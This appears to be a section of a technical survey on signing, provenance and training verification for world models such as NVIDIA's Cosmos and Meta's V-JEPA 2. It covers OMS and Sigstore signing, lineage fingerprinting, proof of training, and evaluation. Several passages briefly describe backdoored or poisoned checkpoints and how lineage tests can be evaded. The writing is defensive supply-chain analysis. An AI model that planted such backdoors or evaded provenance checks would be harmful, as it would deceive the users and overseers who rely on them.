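Users can't reliably find a hidden fault after download, but they can use a digital signature to check that they have the files the publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any type and size.

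### How model signing works

Signing starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single parameter in a 30-gigabyte checkpoint produces a completely different number. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair by trial would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

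A hash doesn't show who published a file, and someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. So the signer also needs a pair of keys. The signer produces signatures with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check them.

The OMS procedure has five steps:

1. The signer computes the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer.
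2. The signer lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The signer signs the whole manifest and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The signer may also record the signature in a public log.
5. The user checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each downloaded file and compares the results with the list.

Let $H$ be the hash function and $F_i$ the file at path $p_i$. The signer computes a manifest $M$ and a signature $\sigma$ with the private key $sk$:

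$M = \{(p_i, H(F_i))\}, \quad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(M)$

The user downloads files $F'_i$ and accepts the model only if $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $M$, checked with the public key, and $H(F'_i) = H(F_i)$ for every file.

One signature covers the whole manifest because separate signatures would let people mix files from different releases. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a drawback of signing each file separately. In a world model, someone could combine the encoder from one release with the dynamics model from another. Both files would be genuine, but the dynamics model would receive latent states it was not trained to process.

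In a small demonstration, Red Hat developers signed a copy of the language model Granite 3.2 and verified it successfully. After they deleted one configuration file, verification failed with a signature mismatch, although the weights hadn't changed.

Hashing a very large checkpoint takes time. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing files in parallel and splitting the largest into portions. A user can then check only the files they plan to load. The signer can also combine all the hashes into a single root hash, which other documents can use to identify this exact version of the model.

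### Whose signature is it?

A valid signature shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the manifest. The user still needs to know whose key it is. Companies often show this with a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation. But a company may use the same key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in the company's name.

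Sigstore, an open-source project that OpenSSF supports, lets developers sign models without long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer or an automated training job proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

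The log also helps a publisher discover misuse. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the log will contain an entry the company didn't expect. This works only if somebody at the company watches the log.

With either kind of signing, users have to decide in advance whose signature they will accept, because if they accept any valid signature, they learn only that somebody signed the file. Sigstore's verification command requires users to specify the expected identity and login service.

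### Which world models have signatures?

NVIDIA, the clearest adopter, says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported that Google was also working on a prototype.

NVIDIA marks version 1.0 of an early Cosmos model as "Signed" on the catalogue page *Cosmos-1.0-Autoregressive-12B* (2025). That version dates from January 2025, two months before NVIDIA says it began signing models, so the company presumably signed older models later.

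It is less clear whether the weights of Cosmos 3, the current family, are signed. NVIDIA offers Cosmos 3 in NGC as a container, a software package that downloads the weights automatically. The container's catalogue page, NVIDIA's *Cosmos3 NIM* (2026), doesn't mention a model signature. NVIDIA's general statement should cover any Cosmos 3 weights in NGC, but a user would have to fetch the signature to be sure.

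NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to check the signatures of models used in its language-model containers. The user finds the container's model profile, looks up the matching version in NGC, downloads that version with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the check. The container already compares its files with stored checksums, but NVIDIA treats the signature check as a separate step. The procedure verifies the new download, not the copy the container is already using.

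Many users will get Cosmos 3 from Hugging Face instead, since NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet on Cosmos, directs people there for the model collection. The models there appear to be unsigned. The top folder of NVIDIA's *Cosmos3-Edge*, the smallest model, contained no signature file three days after its release in July 2026. The video encoder folder in NVIDIA's *Cosmos3-Super* held only the weights and a configuration file. Either model could still have a signature in another folder, but none of the four files in NVIDIA's *GEN3C-Cosmos-7B*, an older model based on Cosmos, is a signature. That model's weights are also in the risky pickle format.

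A user could in principle check a Hugging Face copy of a model against a signature from NGC, because an OMS signature is a separate file and doesn't depend on where the model came from. But the files and their paths would have to match exactly, and NVIDIA may package the two copies differently.

Meta's instructions for V-JEPA 2 don't include a signature check. On the model page *vjepa2 vitl fpc64 256*, Meta shows users how to load the model by name in two lines of code. Users of the other version download the weights directly from a Meta server, according to the project's README as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. A signature may still exist, but a user who follows these instructions would never check it. Meta's engineers contributed to OMS, so the company knows about it. It is unclear whether any other publisher of world models signs its checkpoints.

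### What richer records add

CoSAI distinguishes between claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its other properties, such as a test score. Each claim is an attestation, a signed statement that a named party vouches for. Users decide which parties they trust, then check that the signature is genuine. If a statement turns out to be false, they can stop trusting whoever made it.

The table sets out who usually makes each kind of statement and what an outsider can check.

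| Record | What it contains | Who makes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | File paths and hashes | Publisher | Everything, by recomputing the hashes |
| Model card | Purpose, data, inputs and limits | Publisher | Input formats and some results, by running the model |
| Bill of materials | Earlier models, datasets and software | Publisher | Whether public components match their listed hashes, but not whether the list is complete |
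| Build attestation | Training process and its inputs | Publisher or its training system | The signature, but not the training run |
| Dataset hash | One number that represents the training data | Publisher | Whether a given item was in the hashed collection |
| Signed test result | Score on a stated test | Publisher or an independent tester | The score, by repeating the test |

Anyone can copy a model card. Another Hugging Face user has uploaded a copy of Cosmos3-Edge along with NVIDIA's card, which names NVIDIA as the developer. The card doesn't show whether the weights beside it are NVIDIA's. A publisher using OMS could fix this by including the card in the signed bundle with the weights.

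A signature wouldn't make the model card accurate, though. The *Cosmos 3* card for Cosmos3-Super lists the AgiBot recordings among its private datasets, whereas NVIDIA's technical paper counts AgiBot data as open. The two documents may refer to different recordings, but NVIDIA could sign both without anyone establishing whether they do. The card also lists 340 million YouTube videos, and the generator trained on 348 million video samples in all, so YouTube probably supplied most of the footage, which the technical paper doesn't say.

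A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. For Cosmos3-Nano, it would include Qwen3-VL and the video encoder from Wan2.2. The main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. As *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) points out, these formats describe a model's ancestry without cryptographically verifying it, but publishers can sign the list. Sigstore's signing tool for software containers supports both formats. If a publisher forgot to list a borrowed encoder, the signature would still be valid even though the list was incomplete.

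A build attestation describes how the publisher made the model. SLSA, a framework from ordinary software security, provides a format for it. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal to the model-signing project, points out that OMS signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use the same underlying format. Every statement could then refer to the model's root hash, as ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle* suggests, and a company that downloaded the model could add its own statements to the publisher's. These were proposals for the OMS tools, and CoSAI likewise said that support for signed provenance records was planned for later releases.

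### Hashing the training data

Sharif's proposal, the most ambitious, would link five signed statements in a chain by including in each the hash of the one before it. The statements would cover the training data, the weights, any compressed version, the deployed system and each output.

For the training data, Sharif uses a Merkle tree. The publisher hashes every item, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single number remains. The publisher signs only that number. To prove later that one clip was in the collection, the publisher has to reveal just one hash from each level of the tree. For 348 million videos, the number of levels is:

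$\lceil \log_2(348 \times 10^6) \rceil = 29$

With 32 bytes per hash, the whole proof takes up less than a kilobyte, and the other videos stay private.

This would help with part of the secrecy problem, because an auditor who suspected one supplier's recordings could ask whether a particular file was among them. But the publisher can prove only that a clip was in the collection, not that it was absent, because a re-encoded copy would have a different hash. The signature also doesn't show that the publisher trained on this collection and nothing else. In Sharif's example record, the publisher would fill in both the field reporting zero poisoned items found and the one stating that all the data is licensed.

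For a compressed model, the record would list how far each layer's parameters moved from the original. Unusually large changes could reveal tampering, but even small ones could change which action a planner picks. Signed outputs would help a robot that sends requests to a model on someone else's server, but they add little when the user runs the checkpoint on their own machine.

The draft is a useful design to consider, but it is not yet a standard that publishers can follow. Its only author, Sharif, works at a company called CyberSecAI and submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

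### What a world-model record would need

The examples in Sharif's draft come from language models, with fields for documents and tokens. OMS has no standard fields for robots either, although Maruseac and colleagues plan a section for custom information. A useful record for a world model would need at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera positions, calibration, resolution and frame rate | The user mounts a camera where the model has never seen the scene from |
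| Robot bodies | Each arm, gripper or vehicle, with its share of the data | A good average score hides poor predictions for the user's robot |
| Action conventions | Order, units, coordinate frame and time step | The model reads a command as a different movement |
| Simulators | Name, version and physics settings | Nobody can tell which models learned from a simulator bug |
| Synthetic data | The generator's root hash, its inputs and its share of the data | Users can't trace data from a generator that later proves faulty |
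| Earlier models | Root hash of each, and whether training changed it | Users can't tell whether a flaw in a borrowed encoder is still there |
| Tests | Root hash of the tested model, with the controller and tasks | Users rely on results for a different version |

NVIDIA already provides some of this for Cosmos 3. The Cosmos3-Super card lists ten compatible kinds of motion or robot and how many numbers describe an action for each, such as 10 for a single Franka arm with a gripper and 29 for an AgiBot robot. The card also breaks down synthetic data by the model that generated it, including 15 million images from HiDream-I1 and over a billion captions from Qwen3-VL.

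Documentation of an action convention needs more detail than how many numbers an action contains. NVIDIA describes an action as "robot/agent state or control values", which could mean where the arm is or where it should go. For UMI, a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations, the Cosmos3-Super card lists nine numbers per action, while the *Cosmos 3* card for Cosmos3-Edge lists ten. Users need to know whether this is a real difference between the models or a typing error.

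Frame rate matters too. Cosmos3-Edge can generate video at 12 to 30 frames per second, so a gripper that moves one centimetre per frame travels at 12 centimetres per second at the lowest rate and 30 at the highest. A model that used the wrong rate might predict that a full cup would stay upright when it would spill.

### A file altered on a mirror

Suppose a publisher signs an accurate gripper model. Someone copies it to another website, known as a mirror, and alters the dynamics file so that it predicts 9 for action B when the gripper would reach 5. A user downloads the copy and recomputes the hashes. The dynamics file's hash doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails before the planner makes any decisions.

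The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would be invalid. Signing the new manifest with another key would work only on a user who hadn't specified whose signature to expect.

The easiest option is to delete the signature. The user would then have an unsigned model, which is common on Hugging Face. Signing protects this user only if they refuse unsigned models, which would currently rule out most of the world models discussed above.

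An attacker could also offer an old version. NVIDIA replaced the generator in Cosmos3-Edge on 25 August 2026 without changing the model's name, and told users to refresh their copies. If NVIDIA had signed both versions, the older July files would still pass a signature check, even if NVIDIA had replaced them because of a fault. So users need to know whose signature to accept and which root hash is current. The Hugging Face page isn't always a reliable record of earlier versions, since NVIDIA has merged the whole history of Cosmos3-Super into a single entry.

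### A faulty model from its own publisher

Now suppose the publisher's own training run produced the faulty gripper model. The publisher signs it, so every hash matches and verification succeeds, but the planner still picks B.

The result is the same whether the publisher planted the fault or didn't know about it. A driving company that fine-tuned its model on poisoned footage, as in the yellow delivery rider experiment, would sign the compromised checkpoint in good faith.

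How much a signature proves can depend on when the publisher signs. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in NGC. If an employee altered the weights between training and signing, the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Comparing the two manifests would reveal the change, but not tampering with the training run itself.

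### A fine-tuned derivative

In the last case, a laboratory fine-tunes the sound gripper model on its own recordings, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. Verification fails, as it did for the altered mirror, although nobody has done anything wrong. The hashes can't show how much the fine-tuned model differs from the original.

People already publish such derivatives of Cosmos 3. *Cosmos-H2R*, by rooty2020, provides a fine-tuned checkpoint and its full training configuration. *Cosmos3 quantized transformers* offers compressed versions, including one that reduces Cosmos3-Nano from 30 to 12.4 gigabytes by storing most of its parameters at lower precision. According to the page, the most compressed version's output differs more from the original's. NVIDIA says it has tested Cosmos 3 at only one precision, so its test results don't cover the compressed versions either.

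The laboratory should sign the new model and include the root hash of the original. Users could then follow the chain back to the publisher, but they would have to trust the laboratory's claim that the new model came from the old one. If the laboratory left the encoder unchanged and kept it in a separate file, users could also check that file against the publisher's manifest. If it matched, they would know that the encoder was the original, but it would still contain any backdoor the original had.

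### The case for signing anyway

The main objection to signing is that it certifies where a model came from, not how it behaves. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance or robustness. But CoSAI also claims in its paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if a model fails. That seems wrong, since a valid signature on a faulty model would be good evidence that the producer released it. Red Hat lists preventing model and dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing. Signing can reveal later changes to a model, but the poisoning attacks on world models described earlier happen before the publisher would sign.

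Users may also wrongly take a "Signed" badge to mean that someone has checked the model's predictions. NVIDIA introduces its signing programme by warning that a compromised model could damage equipment or hurt people. Signing would prevent some of those accidents, but not those caused by a faulty training run.

Signing is still worth doing, in my judgment of the evidence, because other safeguards depend on it.

 

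Signing lets users match a test report to their own file. After an accident, everyone else who downloaded the model can use the root hash to check whether they are running the same version. Signing also takes a publisher little effort, and the tools are free. NVIDIA's engineers built it into their release process.

Getting users to check is harder. Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of hash or origin checks in the public code they examined, and NVIDIA's procedure for verifying containers takes several commands. Sigstore proposes that model hubs verify signatures at upload and display the result. This would reach far more people, but anyone who relied on the display would be trusting the hub instead of checking the files.

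Parties other than the publisher can also sign. An independent laboratory could run the gripper model through a set of planning tasks, then sign the results together with the model's root hash. The user would have to trust the laboratory's methods, but a laboratory that measured where the gripper stopped might notice that action B ends at 5.

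## Can a checkpoint's ancestry and training be verified independently?

Users who doubt a laboratory's claim that it fine-tuned someone else's checkpoint can compare the two models for signs of common ancestry, if both are public. Checking how a publisher trained a model is much harder, and nobody appears to have done it for a model as large as Cosmos.

### Comparing weights

The simplest ancestry test measures how similar two models' weights are. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights. The test is easy to defeat because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Someone hiding a model's origin can shuffle the units and rearrange their connections to match, so that the model behaves exactly as before but its weights no longer line up with the original's. In *Training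 Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled four fine-tuned language models this way, and the simple similarity score fell by more than 93%.

They propose a score that shuffling doesn't affect. It applies to networks made of residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input. They multiply a block's output matrix by its input matrix to get $M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$. If a thief shuffles the hidden units with a permutation $P$, the two changes cancel:

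$(W_{\text{out}} P^{\top})(P W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}} = M$

Training gives $M$ a strong diagonal component in any network of this kind, related or not. Thakur and Khoury subtract that component, where $d$ is the width of the network and $I$ is the identity matrix:

$E = M - \frac{\text{tr}(M)}{d} I$

They then measure how closely $E$ matches between the two checkpoints in each block and average the results. Related checkpoints should score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. The cut-off is the reference model's highest score against models known to be unrelated.

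For Llama 2, two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had much more further training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored almost zero. (The paper's text puts all seven below 0.00005, while its table lists one at 0.0004, but neither figure is anywhere near 0.336.)

The test flagged none of the seven unrelated models here, but seven are too few to show that false positives are rare. A test that wrongly flagged 35% of unrelated models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all seven. Thakur and Khoury also perfectly separated 21 related pairs of small language models (about 30 million parameters) from 24 unrelated pairs, but those pairs came from only three reference models.

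You can't tell from a high score which model came first. The method also requires both sets of weights, and the two networks must have the same depth and width. Someone who knows about the test can try to evade it. In a small network, lowering the score to the cut-off reduced the model's performance by 1.5%, a loss that a dishonest publisher might well accept. Getting the score reliably below the cut-off reduced performance by 12%.

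Some other weight-based fingerprints fail after pruning, which removes parameters to make a model smaller. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that on pruned versions of Llama 2, one earlier fingerprint showed almost no similarity to the original model, and another's similarity score stayed below 0.58. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on a model's attention patterns, which scored at least 0.98 on every pruned model tested.

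Publishers can also insert a fingerprint into a model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to encode an owner's identity in a language model's answers, and nearly all of the encoded information survived fine-tuning on three instruction datasets. The fingerprint could help an owner recognise a stolen model, but only if they added it before release.

### Comparing outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for people who can query a model but can't see its weights. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and a set of control models, then counts how often each of the other models produces the same next token as the child. If the suspected parent matches the child significantly more often than every control does, the tester concludes that one of the two derives from the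 other.

In benchmarks with more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Precision is the share of flagged models that were descendants, and recall is the share of descendants that the test flagged. Neither is a false-positive rate, and precision depends on how many of the tested models are descendants. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 10 descend from a faulty one, using a test with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The test would flag 8 of the descendants and about 50 other models.

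Nikolić and colleagues set a 5% significance level, but this limits only the errors that come from sampling prompts. Two medical models trained on similar data may still agree unusually often without sharing an ancestor. On the larger benchmark, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls affected precision even more, and with only four randomly chosen controls, precision on that benchmark fell below 10%.

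The figures also depend on nobody trying to evade the test. An adversary could alter the child's outputs to look less like the parent's.

### A graph instead of a country label

Governments and companies often classify a model by its publisher's home country. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report by Cisco and the model-analysis company VAIL, argues that a graph represents a model's supply chain better than a country label does. The graph's nodes would include datasets, base models, models that generated synthetic data, and the organisations that made or changed each component.

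Researchers studied Nemotron, a family of language models from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA built some of them on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, some on Meta's Llama, and some on its own weights. Cisco's tool compares models' weights, while VAIL's compares their behaviour. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

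| Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Built on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The group averages from both methods follow the order that NVIDIA's documentation would suggest. But when measured by behaviour, the Qwen share of individual models built on Qwen ranged from 0% to 54%, so the method could miss the connection entirely for a particular model. Chang and colleagues say that similarity is evidence of ancestry, not proof. They were testing their own companies' tools.

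The middle row is the most interesting for robotics. The models built on NVIDIA's own parameters look no closer to Qwen than the catalogue average when compared by weights, but they look closer when compared by behaviour. This might be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic data, or because the two catalogues contain different models. Chang and colleagues don't count training on synthetic data as ancestry, but someone tracing a fault in a world model would still need a record of that training.

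### Warning downstream developers

A graph is more useful if it helps people act when an upstream component turns out to be faulty. Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, show how slow it is to find the affected models without one. They started from PLIP, a medical-image model trained partly on images from LAION-5B, a huge dataset in which investigators later found child sexual abuse material. They spent more than 60 hours reading papers and model documentation to find four published healthcare models that used PLIP.

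One proposal would replace this kind of search with a public collection of "unified model records." Each record would list a model's upstream models and datasets, with version numbers, in a format that software can read. If someone flagged a component, software could follow the links and notify the owners of every model that depends on it. Package managers already do something similar for ordinary software. Companies could keep private records that link to the public ones. The collection had just over 50 records when the proposal appeared.

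If researchers found a fault in the video encoder from Wan2.2, a complete graph would lead them to Cosmos3-Nano, then to NVIDIA's driving simulator and the compressed copies that other people have uploaded. If a record were missing, people using the models beyond that gap would get no warning. Lineage tests could help by suggesting links that publishers have left out, which a person could then investigate.

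### The case of Cosmos-Reason2

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 answers questions about images and video and suggests what a robot should do next. It outputs text, so it isn't a simulator, but it belongs to the same family of tools. On the page for *Cosmos-Reason2-8B*, NVIDIA confirms that it post-trained the model from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and kept the same architecture. NVIDIA also names the base model in a field that software can read, which an automatic warning system would need. *Cosmos-Reason2-32B* gives the same kind of ancestry for the largest version.

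The table follows the chain in both directions.

| Link | What passes along it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct → Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Weights | Similarity of the two public checkpoints |
| NVIDIA's datasets → Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Training examples | The named datasets, where they are public |
| Cosmos Reason → Cosmos Curator | Judgements about which footage to keep and how to label it | How the software treats sample footage |
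| Cosmos Curator → models trained on its output | Filtered and labelled data | Only what each developer records |
| Cosmos Reason → GR00T N1.6, a robot model | Reasoning about tasks and scenes | The version used, if NVIDIA specifies it |

The last link comes from NVIDIA (2026), which describes GR00T N1.6 as "integrated with Cosmos Reason". A useful graph would need to specify which version of Cosmos Reason. NVIDIA (2025) built the previous generation on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, so a fault found only in Qwen3-VL wouldn't affect it. NVIDIA also updated Cosmos-Reason2-8B in March 2026 without changing its name, so the graph should identify each upload by its hash.

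An outsider who doubted the first link could try Thakur and Khoury's test, since the two models have the same architecture and public weights. The hard part would be setting the cut-off, which requires several models of exactly this shape that other developers trained from scratch, and such models may not exist.

On the page for the 32-billion-parameter version, NVIDIA answers "Yes" when asked whether there is provenance for all the training datasets. But it lists only the datasets it used itself, not those Alibaba used for Qwen3-VL.

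### Why retraining gives a different file

In ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result has the same hash as the published version. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain why this doesn't work for training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, $(1 + 10^8) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences grow over millions of updates. Two runs of the same procedure can therefore produce different weights, so a mismatched hash is not evidence of tampering.

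Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating out steps that always give the same result, such as preparing data or converting a finished model to lower precision. An outsider could repeat those steps and compare hashes. For example, whoever uploads a compressed copy of Cosmos3-Nano could publish the exact tool and settings so users could recreate the file from NVIDIA's original. Training would still need another kind of evidence.

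### Re-running part of the training

In proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the publisher saves checkpoints throughout training and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and tests whether the result is close enough to the one the publisher saved. The test has to tolerate rounding differences, and a dishonest publisher can exploit that tolerance.

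If a publisher divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies one, a verifier who re-runs 20 at random has only a 2% chance of picking it. Jia and colleagues had the verifier choose the segments with the largest parameter changes instead, but a careful publisher could keep the changes in the falsified segment small. Other researchers later forged records that passed the check with less work than honest training requires.

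*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. The publisher commits to a random seed before training, which leaves less room to manipulate the random choices. The verifier also measures the model's error on the claimed training examples, because a model is temporarily better at predicting examples it has just seen. If the publisher claims to have trained on certain examples in segment 400, the error on them should dip at that point. These checks caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time.

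The dip shows that the model was trained on the listed examples, but it can't rule out training on others. A publisher who added 500 poisoned clips to one segment and left them out of the record might escape detection unless the verifier re-ran that segment. If the attacker can't choose the random seed, fixing it could help against the undetectable backdoor described earlier, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers.

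Re-running 2% of V-JEPA 2's training would take one GPU about 51 days, based on Meta's figure of seven GPU-years for the full training. For the first Cosmos family, the upper estimate for re-running the same share is 50 GPU-years. Storage is also a problem. At 18 bytes per parameter, each saved state of the 14-billion-parameter Cosmos model would take up about 250 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them would need about 250 terabytes. Thakur and Khoury also point out that checkpoints already on the market lack the necessary records, so those models cannot be verified this way unless their publishers happened to keep the records.

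### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

In attested training, the publisher trains the model in a protected part of a processor. The processor records hashes of the code, the data and the finished checkpoint, then signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature without seeing the training data.

This would be slightly awkward for Cosmos, because NVIDIA makes both the model and the GPUs. The publisher also has physical access to the machine, which makes the signing key harder to protect. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted signing keys from an up-to-date server by attaching a device to its memory.

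A publisher can prove cryptographically how a checkpoint was trained, without anyone having to trust a chip. The publisher first commits to the data and starting weights, which fixes them without revealing them, then produces a proof that each update followed the stated procedure. The proof is short and quick to check, but producing it is extremely slow. The publisher also usually has to replace floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that the proof system can handle.

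*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, Kaizen. The table compares it with the other two approaches.

| Method | What the verifier receives | Reported cost | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | Data, code, random seed and saved checkpoints | The repeated share of the training, plus storage | About 1 billion parameters, for the error-dip check by Choi and colleagues |
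| Attested training | Signed report and hashes | Under 7% extra time for typical language-model queries on H100s (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't establish the cost of training | Cesarano and Monperrus say it does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training |
| Cryptographic proof (Kaizen) | Commitments and a 1.6-megabyte proof | 15 minutes per training step to produce, 0.13 seconds to check | 10 million parameters, an image classifier |

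At 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The 15-minute figure is for a network smaller than LeWorldModel, with only 16 images in each step. Proof systems will probably get faster, but they would have to become far faster before anyone could use them for a 14-billion-parameter video generator.

### A correct proof with bad data

If the driving developer who unknowingly fine-tuned VaViM on poisoned footage had produced a flawless cryptographic proof of training, it would show that the checkpoint came from that footage, those starting weights and that code, but the model would still erase the delivery rider in yellow.

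Checking the proof's arithmetic would not have revealed the poisoned clips. But once someone discovered them, the developer couldn't deny having used the footage, and an investigator could use the proof to work out which other models came from that footage.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe how an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint whose training records carry valid signatures. A cryptographic proof would reveal a change to the computation, because the proof would fail, but it wouldn't reveal a change made to the data before the publisher committed to it.

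### What would change for a world model

None of the lineage or training-verification experiments described here used a world model, and there appears to be no published test on one. Some of the methods would probably transfer. Thakur and Khoury found the diagonal pattern behind their score in vision networks as well as language models, including the type of network V-JEPA 2 uses as its encoder, but they didn't test whether the score itself recognises related vision models. They also exclude recurrent networks, so their method doesn't cover DreamerV3's recurrent memory.

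Training data is harder to hand over when it is video. A verifier who re-ran 2% of the first Cosmos pretraining would need roughly two million clips, which NVIDIA may not have the right to share. The verifier would also have to decode, crop and resize each clip exactly as NVIDIA did. DreamerV3 gathers its own data while it learns, so the publisher would have to log everything the agent saw and did. A verifier without the same simulator or robot would have to trust that log.

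Comparing the outputs of world models would need a new test. Nikolić and colleagues count identical tokens, but two world models will almost never predict identical frames or latent states, so a tester would have to decide how similar two predictions must be to count as a match. Latent states also aren't directly comparable, since two encoders can represent the same scene with completely different numbers.

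Correct predictions shared by two world models are weak evidence of common ancestry, because any two good simulators should predict that a dropped cup will fall. Nikolić and colleagues avoid prompts with obvious continuations for much the same reason. Shared mistakes might be the best evidence, such as both models wrongly predicting that a wet glass will stay in the gripper, but even those could come from training on the same footage.

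The parts of a world model may have different histories, as the encoder and predictor do in the robot version of V-JEPA 2. If one part is an exact copy and the other is new, a single score for the whole checkpoint could look like weak evidence of ancestry. Testers should score each part separately and compare hashes for any part the developer left unchanged. A proof of training would also have to cover every part, including borrowed parts whose original training the publisher never saw.

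LeWorldModel would be a sensible place to start, because it takes little compute to train and uses no pretrained components. A verifier could repeat the entire training run several times and measure how much the resulting models differ, both in their weights and in the actions a planner chooses with them. Verifiers would need such measurements to set a fair threshold for how much a larger world model can differ from a retrained copy.

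## What should be evaluated before a world model is reused?

Even if a publisher could prove exactly how it trained a checkpoint, a user would still have to find out whether the model works with their own robot and controller. A model can be useless for control even when it does well on the easiest checks, which are how realistic its predicted video looks and how large its average prediction error is.

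Suppose a gripper lifts a cup, and two models predict the next camera image, which is 256 by 256 pixels. The first model gets everything right except that it leaves the cup on the table. The cup covers 900 pixels, so about 1,800 are wrong: those where the cup should be and those where it shouldn't. If each is off by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is:

$\frac{1800}{256^2} \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.007$

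The second model predicts the lift correctly but makes the whole image too bright by 0.1, so its average squared error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The first model has the lower average error, although only the second would be useful to a planner. Someone watching the first model's video wouldn't notice its mistake unless they knew the command.

Latent models can lose important facts in a similar way. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose a safe action. For example, if a robot is rewarded for moving cups, a full cup and an empty one could have nearly the same latent state.

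### Six things to test

Tests of world models are either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares a predicted sequence with a recording. In a closed-loop test, a controller uses the model to choose an action, carries it out, receives a new observation and chooses again.

| Property | Typical test | How a poor model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Score the sharpness of the frames and their similarity to real video | It shows the wrong event convincingly |
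| Physical consistency | Check contacts and motion, often with a vision-language model as the judge | It shows a plausible fall after a command to lift |
| Response to actions | Give different commands from the same starting image | It handles common commands but not the odd ones a planner tries |
| Long-rollout error | Compare the prediction with a recording after many steps | The recordings contain only sensible actions |
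| Calibrated uncertainty | Compare the model's confidence with how often it is right | Its confidence is accurate only in ordinary scenes |
| Closed-loop success | Count how often the whole system completes a task | The test tasks are easier than the user's |

Calibration matters most when a robot has to decide whether to trust a prediction. If a model gives each of 100 grasps a 95% chance of success and 80 succeed, its confidence is 15 points too high. LeWorldModel predicts a single latent state with no probability attached, so a user would have to estimate uncertainty another way, such as by comparing the predictions of several models. Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint are a weak substitute for separately pretrained models, because the copies share the same pretraining and may all make the same mistake.

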